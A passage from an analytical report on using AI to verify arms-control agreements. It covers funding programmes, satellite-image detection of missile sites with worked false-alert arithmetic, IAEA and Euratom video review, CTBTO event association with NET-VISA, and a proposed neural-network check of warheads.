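Far more money passes through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains American warheads. In the early 2020s its nonproliferation research programme received roughly $700 million a year. Much of this paid for hardware, including sensors on American satellites that detect nuclear explosions, and AI was one of the many areas it funded. NNSA-funded researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, for example, have used machine learning to infer from vibrations and sound whether a research reactor was running.

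The agency also pays for groups of universities to work with its laboratories. In 2019 it awarded $25 million over five years to a consortium on monitoring and verification led by the University of Michigan, and the same amount to one on new technologies led by Georgia Tech. Each award averages $5 million a year, about the total cost of 23 average V Fund projects. The consortia produce papers, detectors and analysis methods. They also train graduates whom the laboratories can hire, which may matter more in the long run.

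The NNSA designs most of these tools for the United States to use alone. An American analyst can rely on a secret model trained on secret data, but Russia or China would have little reason to accept its results. Russia insisted on examining American neutron detectors, even though they are much simpler than a neural network. A tool meant for a treaty would need an open design, or joint development from the start, which would probably make it less sensitive than the best secret tool.

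### Britain, Germany and Switzerland

Britain's largest public programme with a similar name is *Safeguarded AI*. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that backs risky research, has put £59 million into it. Teams work in eight-week stages to build security-critical software, using AI to help produce machine-checked proofs that the software has the required properties. Here "verification" means proving something about software, not checking whether a state is keeping an agreement.

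ARIA also funded the University of Birmingham's *Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification*, which ran from April 2025 to September 2026. Its title describes a problem that arms inspectors also face: how to check a system whose owner won't reveal it. A method that let a company prove to a regulator that its model is safe might also let one military prove something about a model to another military, which would be much more suspicious than a regulator.

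German researchers have studied AI as a verification tool more directly. *AI for arms control* (2022), from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), called AI a very promising addition to inspectors' equipment but a more difficult one than drones, and said that exaggerated hopes and unjustified fears dominated the debate. In 2023 PRIF helped launch a research cluster that brings natural scientists and engineers into arms control, with support from the German foreign ministry. According to PRIF, AI is relevant to almost all of the cluster's research topics, both as a military technology and as a possible aid to arms control.

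Switzerland has funded *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a project of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) on how governments negotiate verification. The project isn't about AI, but a new tool is useless until negotiators have agreed where inspectors can take it and what its readings mean, and few AI researchers have experience with such negotiations.

### Institutes and charities

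Non-governmental groups do much of the research on AI as a verification tool, usually as part of a broader programme. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in California had at least three such lines of work in 2023 (CNS 2023). Ian Stewart was testing large language models on documents and other open sources. Jeffrey Lewis led a team that tracked nuclear developments in commercial satellite images. Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress was examining agent-based models, which simulate many software actors that follow set rules, to see whether they could help with arms control negotiations or verification.

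In a pilot project, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, used machine learning to search large public datasets of trade records for signs of illegal nuclear trade. Governments later sanctioned some of the firms and people the project identified. The method therefore found some real suspects, but the sanctions don't show how many innocent traders it also flagged. A false accusation would do more damage in a treaty dispute than in a search for leads.

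Other well-known institutes have mostly studied AI as something to limit rather than as a verification tool. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, has supported the Federation of American Scientists' work on AI and global risks, including AI in nuclear command. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, paid for SIPRI's first large project on AI and nuclear risk. UNIDIR depends almost entirely on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* examines several possible AI agreements and makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how hard they would be to verify.

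The donors' interests explain part of this imbalance. A foundation worried about AI is more likely to fund a study of AI's dangers than a better way to count missile launchers. Since February 2026, the governments that might want a better method have had no treaty that requires counting launchers.

### The case for doing more

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argued at a major machine-learning conference in 2026 that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, so they already employed the scientists who understood them, whereas private companies lead the development of AI and most people who understand it have never dealt with a treaty. Their paper gives their own views, not the laboratory's.

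Fujimoto and Benz's agenda starts with tools for verifying military AI. States would have to agree which parts of a system to share with inspectors, such as its parameters, code, training data or logs. They also suggest limiting computing power for military AI only, which would avoid holding back civilian uses. They suspect that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military systems than in AI generally, and want experiments to test this. The link may hold for large models that plan operations, but it is unlikely to hold for attack warning, where even a small model could be dangerous.

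They also want research into cooperation between adversaries, including simulated negotiations, and into ways of detecting a gradual loss of human control before it has gone too far. AI systems might also join the international expert networks that advise on arms control. In these proposals AI is a tool, but more for reaching and maintaining agreements than for checking them.

Fujimoto and Benz take seriously the objections of critics, who say that arms control exposes weaknesses an enemy can exploit, that it can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power, and that it can't change the conflicting interests behind an arms race. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. It still has no verification system after decades of talks, partly because so many governments and companies do biological research and most of the technology also has peaceful uses. Fujimoto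 and Benz concede that military AI will probably be even harder to verify, but they reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, and that if agreements are too risky for now, states should proceed cautiously with AI and keep talking. Their reply is a good reason to do the research, though it doesn't show that the research will succeed.

Panda and McKeon want the nuclear and AI communities to talk more and propose an "expert verification exchange". They observe that AI specialists who borrow from nuclear history often confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that nuclear material inside a country stays in civilian use, while arms control partners check each other's compliance with limits they have negotiated. A researcher who confuses the two may build a tool for an international inspectorate when the only available users are two rivals that distrust each other. They add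 that even excellent technical work has to be turned into a diplomatic agreement and a lasting institution.

Such an exchange would be cheap. A grant the size of an average V Fund project could pay for several meetings between people who have inspected missile bases and people who train models. Testing their ideas would cost much more, and no funder has publicly set aside money for that.

| Funder | Sum | Question | Published result |
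|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department, V Fund | $213,000 per project on average, 2021–2023 | How to verify arms agreements, including with AI in one early call | No known public study of AI as a verification tool |
| US State Department, former arms control bureau | Not known | What risks AI brings to nuclear command | Wehsener and colleagues, 2023 |
| US State Department, merged bureau | $4 million | How to stop misuse of chemical and biological AI models | None yet; applications closed in July 2026 |
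| NNSA, two university consortia | $25 million each over five years from 2019 | How to detect and monitor nuclear activity | Papers, detectors and analysis methods |
| ARIA, Britain | £59 million | Whether AI can help prove critical software secure | Programme still running |
| German foreign ministry, research cluster | Not known | How new technologies, including AI, affect arms control | Articles and reports |
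| Nuclear Threat Initiative, with C4ADS | Not known | Whether machine learning can find illegal nuclear trade | Report on a pilot project |

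## AI that searches satellite images for weapons

Russia is unlikely to let American inspectors back onto its missile bases soon. *Inspections without Inspectors*, a report by Morić and Korda (2025) for the Federation of American Scientists, therefore proposes using satellites to check New START's old limits, with AI helping to sort the images. It calls this approach "cooperative technical means". Each state would refrain from interfering with the other's satellites, as New START required, and would also make its own weapons easier for them to photograph.

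### What each side would declare and show

Each state would declare the number, type and location of its deployed missiles, bombers and warheads, and report when it built or scrapped any. It might also have to give notice before loading a missile into a silo, which New START didn't require.

The other side could then name a silo and a time window, and the host would have to open the silo door while a satellite passed overhead. The agreement would cap the number of such checks each year.

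| Weapon | What the owner would show | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | The inside, with the door open | Whether it holds a missile |
| Submarine | Open missile hatches, in port | Which tubes are loaded |
| Heavy bomber | A code painted on the fuselage or wings | Its type, and whether it is at its declared base |
| Mobile launcher | The vehicle in the open, with a code or base marking | How many are at each base |
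| Deployed warheads | The front of a chosen missile, uncovered | The most warheads it could be carrying |
| Stored warheads | Access roads covered in sand or crossed by chains | Whether vehicles have come or gone |

At air bases, AI would count the aircraft in radar images and pick out the nuclear bombers. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but their images don't show the codes painted on the aircraft. The AI would therefore point a high-resolution optical camera at the base when the sky cleared, so that someone could read them.

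The software would also monitor warhead stores for unannounced traffic. A radar satellite records the phase of each echo, which is the point the returning wave has reached in its cycle. If the satellite repeats its path and nothing on the ground has moved, the phases match. A truck that crosses a sandy road between passes disturbs the surface enough to spoil the match, so its tracks show up even if no satellite imaged the truck. The software would alert analysts to such changes.

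Human analysts would interpret the alerts, and the governments would take disputes to a joint body like New START's commission. Morić and Korda expect the evidence of cheating to be a pattern, such as "maintenance" at a silo far more often than normal, rather than a single damning image. They consider a refusal to explain something a better sign of cheating than most of what inspectors find on a visit.

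The main advantage of satellite images is that they reveal few of the host's secrets. In the earlier illustration of inspections, no deal was possible when S, the value of the secrets at risk, was too high. S should be much lower here, because a camera a few hundred kilometres up can't show how a warhead is built and the host chooses what to leave uncovered. The deal could also be informal, which would avoid a vote in the US Senate and make it easier for China to join. UNIDIR (2025) describes an even looser arrangement called "demonstrative verification", in which a state makes a commitment on its own and publishes a way for others to check it, for example with commercial satellites.

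### From image to alert

Morić and Korda use radar images of one Russian air base to illustrate how aircraft can be counted. Searching a whole region for undeclared weapons is much harder. The most informative public test of such a search is from 2020, which is old for AI, but it shows each step clearly.

*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for air-defence missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China, an area roughly the size of Portugal. Such sites are about as rare as nuclear launchers, and the area had 16 known ones.

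They first chose images in which each pixel covers one metre of ground. They then collected labelled examples of 101 missile sites from elsewhere in China and 404 nearby places without one. They kept the search area out of the training data so that the program could not simply memorise the sites there. They also made thousands of altered copies of each example, such as rotated or shifted versions, so that the program would recognise a site from any angle.

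They then trained a detector, a program that scores each small piece of an image by how much it looks like a missile site. The detector scanned 19.7 million overlapping pieces, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Several pieces often showed the same object, so the software merged neighbouring ones into 354 candidate locations. It ranked these by their combined scores so that analysts could start with the most likely.

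In trials on the labelled examples, the detector recognised 99 per cent of the missile sites and wrongly flagged only 0.25 per cent of the other places. In the real search, it found all 16 missile sites but also wrongly flagged 338 other places.

### Why most alerts are false

Sensitivity is the share of real targets that a detector finds, which in this search was 100 per cent. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, which was 4.5 per cent. A detector that rarely flags a harmless case has a low false-positive rate, but it can still have very low precision if harmless cases far outnumber real targets.

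Suppose that 20 out of 100,000 image tiles show a mobile missile launcher. A detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other tiles. It produces 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is

18 / (18 + 1,000) ≈ 0.018,

or less than 2 per cent. For half of its alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 18 tiles in 100,000.

Even this detector would save a lot of work. At one minute per tile, an analyst could check its alerts in about 17 hours, while checking every tile would take about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year. Cannaday and colleagues describe an earlier search of the same part of China in which people reviewed about 2,100 candidates in an average of 42 minutes, or just over a second each. This was 81 times faster than searching the images by eye. But Cannaday and colleagues warn of "error fatigue", in which analysts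 who see one false alert after another lose faith in the software.

A second sensor can reduce the number of alerts that reach the analyst. Suppose a radar satellite images every flagged place again before any launcher has driven away, and its software confirms 90 per cent of the real launchers and 5 per cent of the false alerts. Suppose also that the analyst accepts 95 per cent of the real launchers she sees and 2 per cent of the false alerts.

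| Checks | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Launchers missed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 2 |
| Detector, then radar | 16 | 50 | 24% | 4 |
| Detector, then analyst | 17 | 20 | 46% | 3 |
| Detector, then radar, then analyst | 15 | 1 | 94% | 5 |

Each check removes false alerts but also misses some launchers. Radar also helps much less if it produces the same false alerts as the optical detector. If half of the 1,000 false alerts are long lorries that look like launchers to both sensors, about 525 false alerts remain after the radar check, and only 3 per cent of all remaining alerts are actual launchers.

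Cannaday and colleagues tried a different second check. They trained more detectors to find parts of a missile site, such as launch pads and launch vehicles, in sharper images of each candidate. The best combination that kept all 16 sites cut the false alerts from 338 to 39. A stricter one cut them to 11 but missed one site. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tried more than 200 combinations and chose the best using the same 16 sites. Sixteen sites is also a small sample, since a detector that finds only 83 per cent of such sites would still find all 16 about one time in 20.

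Declarations could help more than any of these checks. Suppose the software in the launcher example searches only 1,000 tiles of declared bases, 200 of which show a launcher. With the same error rates, it would produce 180 true alerts and 8 false ones, so about 96 per cent of its alerts would be right. The data exchanges that Morić and Korda want to revive would probably improve the AI's results more than a better detector would. But finding a launcher hidden away from the declared bases would still require searching the wider area, where only 20 of the 100,000 tiles in the example show a launcher.

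### Newer detectors

Some newer detectors are language models that can also read images. In *MilChat*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) tested several on 203 images of air-defence missile sites and 100 civilian images. They asked each model to explain each image in detail, and counted a site as found if the answer included the word "military", "missile" or "silo".

OpenAI's GPT-4o found 32 per cent of the missile sites, and its reasoning model o1 found 13 per cent. The researchers trained a small model of their own, with 2 billion parameters, on about 300 images. They rewarded it for using military terms when it described missile sites and for avoiding them when it described civilian scenes. It found 80.8 per cent of the sites and wrongly flagged two of the civilian images.

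Köksal and Alatan report this last result as 98 per cent precision, but they calculated it from the civilian images alone, so it means a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. In the example with 20 launchers in 100,000 tiles, a detector with these rates would give about 16 true alerts and 2,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts would be correct. The 2 per cent rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 100 images.

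The test was also harder than a random sample would have been, because 188 of its 203 military images were ones that Qwen2-VL, a large Chinese model, had failed to describe as military. The wording of the question also mattered a lot. Qwen2-VL identified 101 of the full set of 318 military images when given the open-ended request, and 245 when asked a yes-or-no question. The researchers didn't report how many civilian scenes it would label military in response to the same yes-or-no question.

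The general models in this test are well out of date, and the best ones of late 2026 would presumably do better. But there seems to be no public test of these newer models on missile sites, or of any recent detector on nuclear missile silos or mobile launchers. Sellers offer less detailed figures. *AI tool accelerates SAR image analysis with automated object detection* (Clarence Oxford, 2025) reports that the radar satellite company ICEYE and its partner SATIM advertise "over 90 percent accuracy" at identifying vessels, aircraft and vehicles. Without a false-positive rate, a buyer can't work out how many alerts would be right.

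### Few examples, and weapons in disguise

In the 2020 test, the Missouri researchers had 101 Chinese sites to learn from because China has built so many. A new type of launcher might have appeared in only a few parade photographs. Morić and Korda point out that missile silos are a nearly 70-year-old technology and look much the same everywhere, which helped analysts recognise them in China. Digging a silo also leaves a large heap of earth, about 1,100 cubic metres for an American Minuteman. Bombers, submarines and mobile launchers are harder to spot during construction, but they come from a few well-known assembly buildings that satellites can watch. The proposed inspections would also help, because each launcher a state displayed would provide another labelled image. These points address the shortage of example images well for silos, but less well for a new launcher that looks like an ordinary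 lorry.

Hiding a weapon sometimes draws attention to it. China covered some new silos with inflatable domes, both to keep out desert weather and to hide them from satellites. In *Eyes in the Sky*, Korda (2026) recounts how his colleague Hans Kristensen used a short video from Chinese state media to find a training area with these domes. In 2021 Korda and other researchers looked for the same domes elsewhere and found three more fields, with room for 320 silos, more than twice as many as Russia operates. Analysts who had seen one dome knew what to look for, but a detector trained only on uncovered silos might have missed all of them.

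Köksal and Alatan's model missed sites under camouflage or thick vegetation, and it mistook industrial plants and circular fields for missile sites. They think it relies heavily on shapes, which a state could exploit by changing a site's layout. A painted pattern that looks meaningless to a person can make a neural network misidentify an object. Someone who can tamper with the training images can teach a detector to ignore anything that carries a particular mark. Jingjie He's *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026) deals with such threats to AI that analyses satellite images.

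Because satellites follow predictable orbits, a state could also try to cheat by loading a silo while none was overhead. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading one large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, and they argue that satellites only have to pass more often than that. Mobile launchers can move much faster, but they were a problem for inspectors too. Under New START, Russia did not have to lock down a base until an hour after an inspection was announced, which was often long enough to drive launchers out.

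Decoys are harder to deal with. A state could put an inflatable missile in an empty silo, or cover a real missile so that the silo looked empty. Morić and Korda suggest painting missile covers in distinctive colours, lighting the inside of silos and placing radar reflectors in empty ones. These steps would help an honest state show that it was complying, but a dishonest one could paint its decoys too. The difficulty of cheating on a large scale is a stronger safeguard. A few hidden missiles might escape notice, but hundreds would need crews, fences, roads and storage, and each one would increase the chance of a mistake. This may be enough to meet Nitze's test of effective verification.

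### Altered images and missing ones

On 30 July 2026 Google added a tool to Google Earth that let users type a description and get a fake satellite image of a real place. Korda used it to put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) shows how similar the two look. Google withdrew the tool the next day. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports that Google said the images carried a watermark and that other Google Earth users couldn't see them in the normal view.

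Fake satellite images were already circulating by then. In March 2026 the Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted an image of what it said was a destroyed American radar in Qatar. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that researchers traced the image to an old Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain, which someone had altered with AI.

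Korda doesn't expect such fakes to fool another country's military intelligence, which has its own satellites. But Morić and Korda see an advantage in commercial images because a government could publish them to expose a violation without revealing what its spy satellites can do. That advantage shrinks if the accused state can call any picture a fake, or release a fake of its own.

In August 2026, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory published a prototype set of test images for programs that try to find which pixels in a satellite image someone has changed, according to Geoawesome's *Satellite Deepfakes Need More Than a “Real or Fake” Label* (2026). Finding the changed pixels is a more useful test than labelling whole images real or fake, because the most dangerous forgery may be a genuine picture with one aircraft added. Another method is to have the satellite record a cryptographic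 hash when it takes a picture. Anyone could then detect later changes, though they would have to trust the satellite's operator. Operators and dealers don't always deserve that trust. A Dutch company once sold the Federation of American Scientists a doctored image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands.

Suppliers can also stop selling images. On 4 April 2026 the Californian company Planet Labs told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone. Shakil (2026) reports that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do this. The Columbia Journalism Review adds that Planet applied the block retroactively to images from early March, and had earlier worried that adversaries might use its images to choose targets. So if an agreement depended on American companies, Washington could cut off the images during a crisis, when other governments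 would most want them.

The United States, Russia and China could instead use their own satellites, which may also take much sharper pictures. In 2019 Donald Trump tweeted a classified picture of an Iranian launch site, and analysts worked out from it that American spy satellites could see details of 10 centimetres or smaller. Korda reports that several companies now offer a resolution of 25 centimetres or better. The difference matters for some of the proposed checks. In one commercial image with 30-centimetre resolution, Morić and Korda could see into a submarine's open missile tubes but couldn't tell whether they contained missile canisters or protective seals. A country with few satellites of its own, or an international inspectorate, would have to accept such doubts and depend on the suppliers' decisions. It could reduce that dependence by buying from companies in several countries.

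### Warheads inside a missile

A closed missile looks the same from above whether it carries one warhead or ten. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American defence think tank, argues that satellites and other national technical means can't count deployed warheads without rules that assign each missile a set number of warheads. New START had no such rules for missiles. The institute adds that the United States would not have worked so hard to get the Soviet Union to accept inspections in earlier treaties if it could have done without them.

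Morić and Korda propose two answers. One is to adopt the missing counting rule and treat every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, much as New START counted each bomber as one. This makes counting easy, but the count may be wrong. If an agreement assigned four warheads to a missile that can carry ten, a state with 50 such missiles could add 300 warheads without changing its official total. Assigning ten would close that gap but would penalise a state that loaded only four.

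They also propose that the host uncover the front of a missile chosen by the other side, so that a satellite can photograph the cone-shaped re-entry vehicles that hold the warheads. The host would learn which missile had been chosen only when it was too late to remove any warheads. Satellites couldn't show whether a cone held a warhead or was a decoy, so the count would be a maximum. That is acceptable for checking a limit, because a state gains little by making its total look higher than it is. It wouldn't be enough for an agreement to dismantle warheads, because a state could get credit for destroying decoys.

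### What the images can't show about command

Even if every part of this worked, it would not verify a pledge of human control. BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* notes that a software update can change command and control functions "without any visible hardware change". A detector also needs labelled examples to learn from, and nobody has satellite images showing how command centres that delegate functions to AI differ from those that don't.

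The search for launchers could still affect how much governments want to automate. A government has less reason to plan for the worst if it is confident it would notice a rival's build-up. But software that counts mobile launchers in peacetime could help target them in a war, and a government that expects to lose its launchers in a first strike has more reason to want a faster, more automated warning system. Morić and Korda would let a country hide or remove simple base markings when its launchers go on patrol. This would limit how much the agreement helped an attacker, but not what the attacker's own satellites and software could find.

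## AI in nuclear safeguards and test-ban monitoring

AI has advanced furthest as a verification tool at two Vienna organisations that already had plenty of data and the right to collect more. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Software can learn from all of the seismic events that CTBTO analysts confirmed between 2018 and 2021, about 134 a day, whereas the researchers who searched China for missile sites had 101 examples to train their detector.

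### Watching casks on video

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Inspectors visit most sites only occasionally, so cameras record what happens between visits. The IAEA maintained over 1,300 cameras in 2021, and inspectors have to review the footage.

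Some of the most tedious footage to review comes from CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, where workers move spent fuel from cooling ponds to dry storage in large casks. Inspectors check that the casks went where the operator declared. Traditional review software flags any movement, including people walking past. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes a replacement that the IAEA built with its inspectors. The cameras send images to the agency's servers, where neural networks trained to recognise casks detect when they move. The review software marks these events and fills in a draft report, and an inspector decides what each event means. In tests, the networks were far more accurate than the motion detector.

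In early 2020, participants at an IAEA workshop were still discussing how to bring AI into video review. By August 2025, the IAEA had authorised its use at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It is therefore a working tool, but at very few of the sites the agency inspects.

Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is introducing a similar tool across the EU. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), it can cut the number of events that inspectors review closely from 700 in six months to 11. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, explain that the tool trains a separate model for each camera and area of interest because objects and activities vary so much between facilities. A general vision model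 turns each image into a set of numbers, which a small classifier uses to label the image relevant or irrelevant. Inspectors train the classifier themselves by labelling images that the software selects as most useful for training, and the software then spreads those labels to similar images.

The Joint Research Centre, the tool's developer, says it still catches everything that matters and leaves inspectors in full control. But inspectors directly control only the 11 events they review, while the software dismisses the other 689. If inspectors checked 50 of those at random, they would have about a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one relevant event if the software had wrongly dismissed ten, but only a 7 per cent chance if it had dismissed one. Spot checks can therefore reveal a model that misses many relevant events, but would probably miss a single well-hidden removal of fuel.

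### Measurements and documents

The IAEA also uses or has tried AI on other kinds of evidence.

| Input | What the software does | What a person does next | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation readings and images of spent fuel | Estimates whether the fuel matches its declaration | Confirms the result or measures again | Experimental in 2021 |
| Scientific papers, trade data and other open sources | Collects items and ranks them by relevance | Judges whether an item matters | In use, still under development |
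| Declarations on paper | Extracts entries for a database | Checks the entries | Introduced by 2025 |
| Staff questions about administrative work | Answers with a language model kept offline | Checks and uses the answer | Introduced by 2025 |

Spent fuel in a pond gives off a faint blue glow called Cherenkov light, which inspectors use to distinguish real fuel from dummies. It also emits gamma rays, whose energies reveal which radioactive materials are present. Computer simulations can provide both kinds of data for training AI. According to *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021), AI was sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments, but not accurate enough to work alone. The IAEA has since authorised a partly autonomous robot that views the glow from the water's surface. This speeds up the measurement and reduces staff's exposure to radiation,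 but it is not the same as letting a neural network judge the fuel.

Newer models can search images by text, so an inspector could search for "yellow crane" without first training a crane detector. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of such tools and their demonstration at a training exercise. The developers processed the images overnight and showed participants the results on the last day.

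### Linking signals to one event

The CTBTO has a harder search problem than the IAEA, because an explosion could happen anywhere. As of November 2025, the CTBTO had certified 307 of 337 planned monitoring facilities, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. About half are seismic stations, and others detect sound in the air or the oceans, or radioactive material in the air.

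Software first compares the strength of a station's signal over the last few moments with its average over a longer period. If the ratio jumps, the software records a detection and estimates the wave's direction and speed. The detections then go to a program called Global Association, which the CTBTO has used since 2001 to work out which detections at different stations came from the same event. The program divides the Earth into cells and looks for detections that would fit an event in each one. The final automatic list of events is ready within six hours, and analysts then correct it.

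NET-VISA, a machine-learning program, uses probabilities to address the same problem. It uses events that analysts have reviewed to estimate quantities such as how often each station detects events of a given size and how far arrival times stray from predictions. It then compares two explanations for a set of detections: an event caused them, or they occurred together by chance.

Suppose a real event would trigger each station at the predicted moment with probability 0.8, while noise would do so with probability 0.01. These numbers are invented. Three matching detections favour a real event by a factor of

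(0.8 / 0.01)³ = 512,000.

If the odds of an event at that place and time were 1 to 100,000 beforehand, they are now about 5 to 1. A fourth station that should have detected the event but didn't would multiply the odds by 0.2/0.99, bringing them to about even. Conventional methods locate an event using only the stations that detected it, whereas NET-VISA also uses the stations that didn't.

All CTBTO analysts have used NET-VISA alongside the older program since January 2018. The organisation compared both programs' automatic event lists with its reviewed bulletin from July 2018 to July 2019.

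| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed events it found | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| Reviewed events it missed | 30.2% | 13.6% |
| Its own events that were not in the bulletin | 55.9% | 52.5% |

NET-VISA missed fewer than half as many events as Global Association, but more than half of the events it listed didn't match the bulletin. Some of those events may have been real but too small to meet the bulletin's formal criteria. The bulletin is also an imperfect standard, because analysts build it partly from the two programs' lists. An independent check with data from 2013 supports the result. It used events that seismologists had located to within five kilometres by other means, and NET-VISA found more of them than either Global Association or the analysts did.

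In another test, two analysts examined 116 extra events that NET-VISA proposed for three days of data the CTBTO had already reviewed. They accepted 42 as real events that people and the older software had missed, although only six were large and clear enough for the reviewed bulletin.

Analysts confirmed 4.6 per cent more events in the 1,200 days after NET-VISA's introduction than in the 1,200 days before it, or about seven more a day. NET-VISA has therefore given analysts more to do, whereas Euratom's video tool reduces the number of events people have to review.

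The older program, Global Association, is still useful because it can detect events that NET-VISA misses. *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association*, which also tested NET-VISA against Chinese earthquake records, found some such events, although NET-VISA was generally better. According to the CTBTO (2023), NET-VISA also forms some events that don't meet the organization's formal definition of an event. Applying that definition reduces its performance by 5 per cent.

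NET-VISA also uses a map of past earthquakes, which might lead it to overlook an explosion where earthquakes are rare. To prevent this, its designers gave every place on Earth some probability of an event. For North Korea's nuclear test in February 2013, the unusual location lowered the score by only 12.7 points, to 821.5. If an explosion were much smaller and only a few stations detected it, there would be less evidence to offset such a penalty.

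Newer neural networks can also mark when a seismic wave arrives, which would improve the detections that NET-VISA uses. But *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* (2026) explains that networks trained on nearby earthquakes often do poorly on distant ones. This matters to the CTBTO because its stations are spread thinly around the world. Its data centre was still looking for new ways to use machine learning when *HPC Workshop for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Chi, 2025) invited researchers to Vienna for May 2026.

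### Earthquake or explosion

Once analysts have confirmed an event, they need to know what caused it. One of the main tests, which seismologists developed in the 1960s and still use, compares surface waves with waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Another compares two types of interior wave, compression and shear, because explosions mainly produce compression waves, while an earthquake's sideways slip also produces strong shear waves.

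Researchers have tried combining such measurements with neural networks, as in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (2022). *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) instead sorts events into seven classes, including nuclear explosions and "damaging", "felt" and "generic" earthquakes. These three earthquake classes differ partly in whether anyone lived nearby. A high overall score across the seven classes would be a poor measure of how many nuclear tests the program would miss.

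Machine learning has helped less here than in linking signals because it has few recent nuclear explosions to learn from. North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017 make up most of those since 1998. Researchers can add Cold War recordings, mine blasts and other chemical explosions, but a classifier trained on these may learn the features of a particular region or instrument.

Seismic waves also can't show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. Radioactive gas can show that it was nuclear, if some escapes and the wind carries it to a monitoring station. Analysts then use weather models to trace the gas back to its source. The CTBTO has asked researchers how machine learning could help with these models, so this use is still at an early stage.

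The CTBTO leaves member governments to judge whether a country has tested a bomb. It screens out events that look natural and gives them its data. The treaty can't enter into force until nine more countries ratify it. If it does, member governments will be able to request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's executive council must approve.

### A neural network that checks warheads

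Scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have proposed using AI to tell real nuclear warheads from fakes. Zero-knowledge methods, such as the one Philippe and colleagues tested, compare a warhead with a trusted reference. The reference has to be the same design and might leak secrets. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing it with a neural network.

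In their design, a neutron source makes uranium in the warhead undergo fission and release more neutrons. These pass through a wall of 400 holes, 60 per cent of which the host has filled with plastic rods in a secret random pattern. The rods scatter the neutrons and scramble the picture of the warhead before it reaches 1,024 detectors. The neural network takes the detectors' counts and outputs only whether the object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

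Lyu and colleagues produced the training data by computer simulation. One simulated warhead contained 12 kilograms of uranium, 96.3 per cent of it uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In one fake, that share was only 49 per cent, and another contained 4 kilograms less uranium. Both fakes produced visibly fewer neutrons. The researchers report good results but no error rate, and they have not tested the method on real warheads.

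The network also accepts loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead. Lyu and colleagues see this as evidence that it hasn't learned the secret design. But a state could hand over these pieces for dismantlement and keep its warheads. The method would suit an agreement to give up bomb material better than one to destroy particular weapons. It detects uranium-235, so it would need changes to check plutonium.

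The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) lists training and testing the AI on sensitive data, including real warhead specifications, as one of the project's main hurdles. Lyu and colleagues address this by having the two sides work together. The inspected state declares its nuclear material and supervises the inspectors as they build the simulations. Both sides then run the simulations, train the network and seal it. At the inspection, the inspectors choose the equipment from a numbered stock, and the inspected state arranges the rods.

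A host would probably want more protection than this. A network can retain traces of its training data, so the host might insist on destroying the network after the inspection. Inspectors who saw the detector counts from many walls could also average them, which would cancel out much of the scrambling and might reveal the warhead's shape. The host would need to limit the number of measurements or hide the counts.

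Homomorphic encryption is one way to hide warhead readings. It lets a computer analyse the readings without decrypting them, so the computer's operator never sees them. In one simulated trial, a small neural network that compared encrypted readings with those of a trusted warhead classified 93.4 per cent of its test samples correctly, against 100 per cent without encryption. At the same error rate, inspectors checking 1,000 warheads would get about 66 wrong answers.

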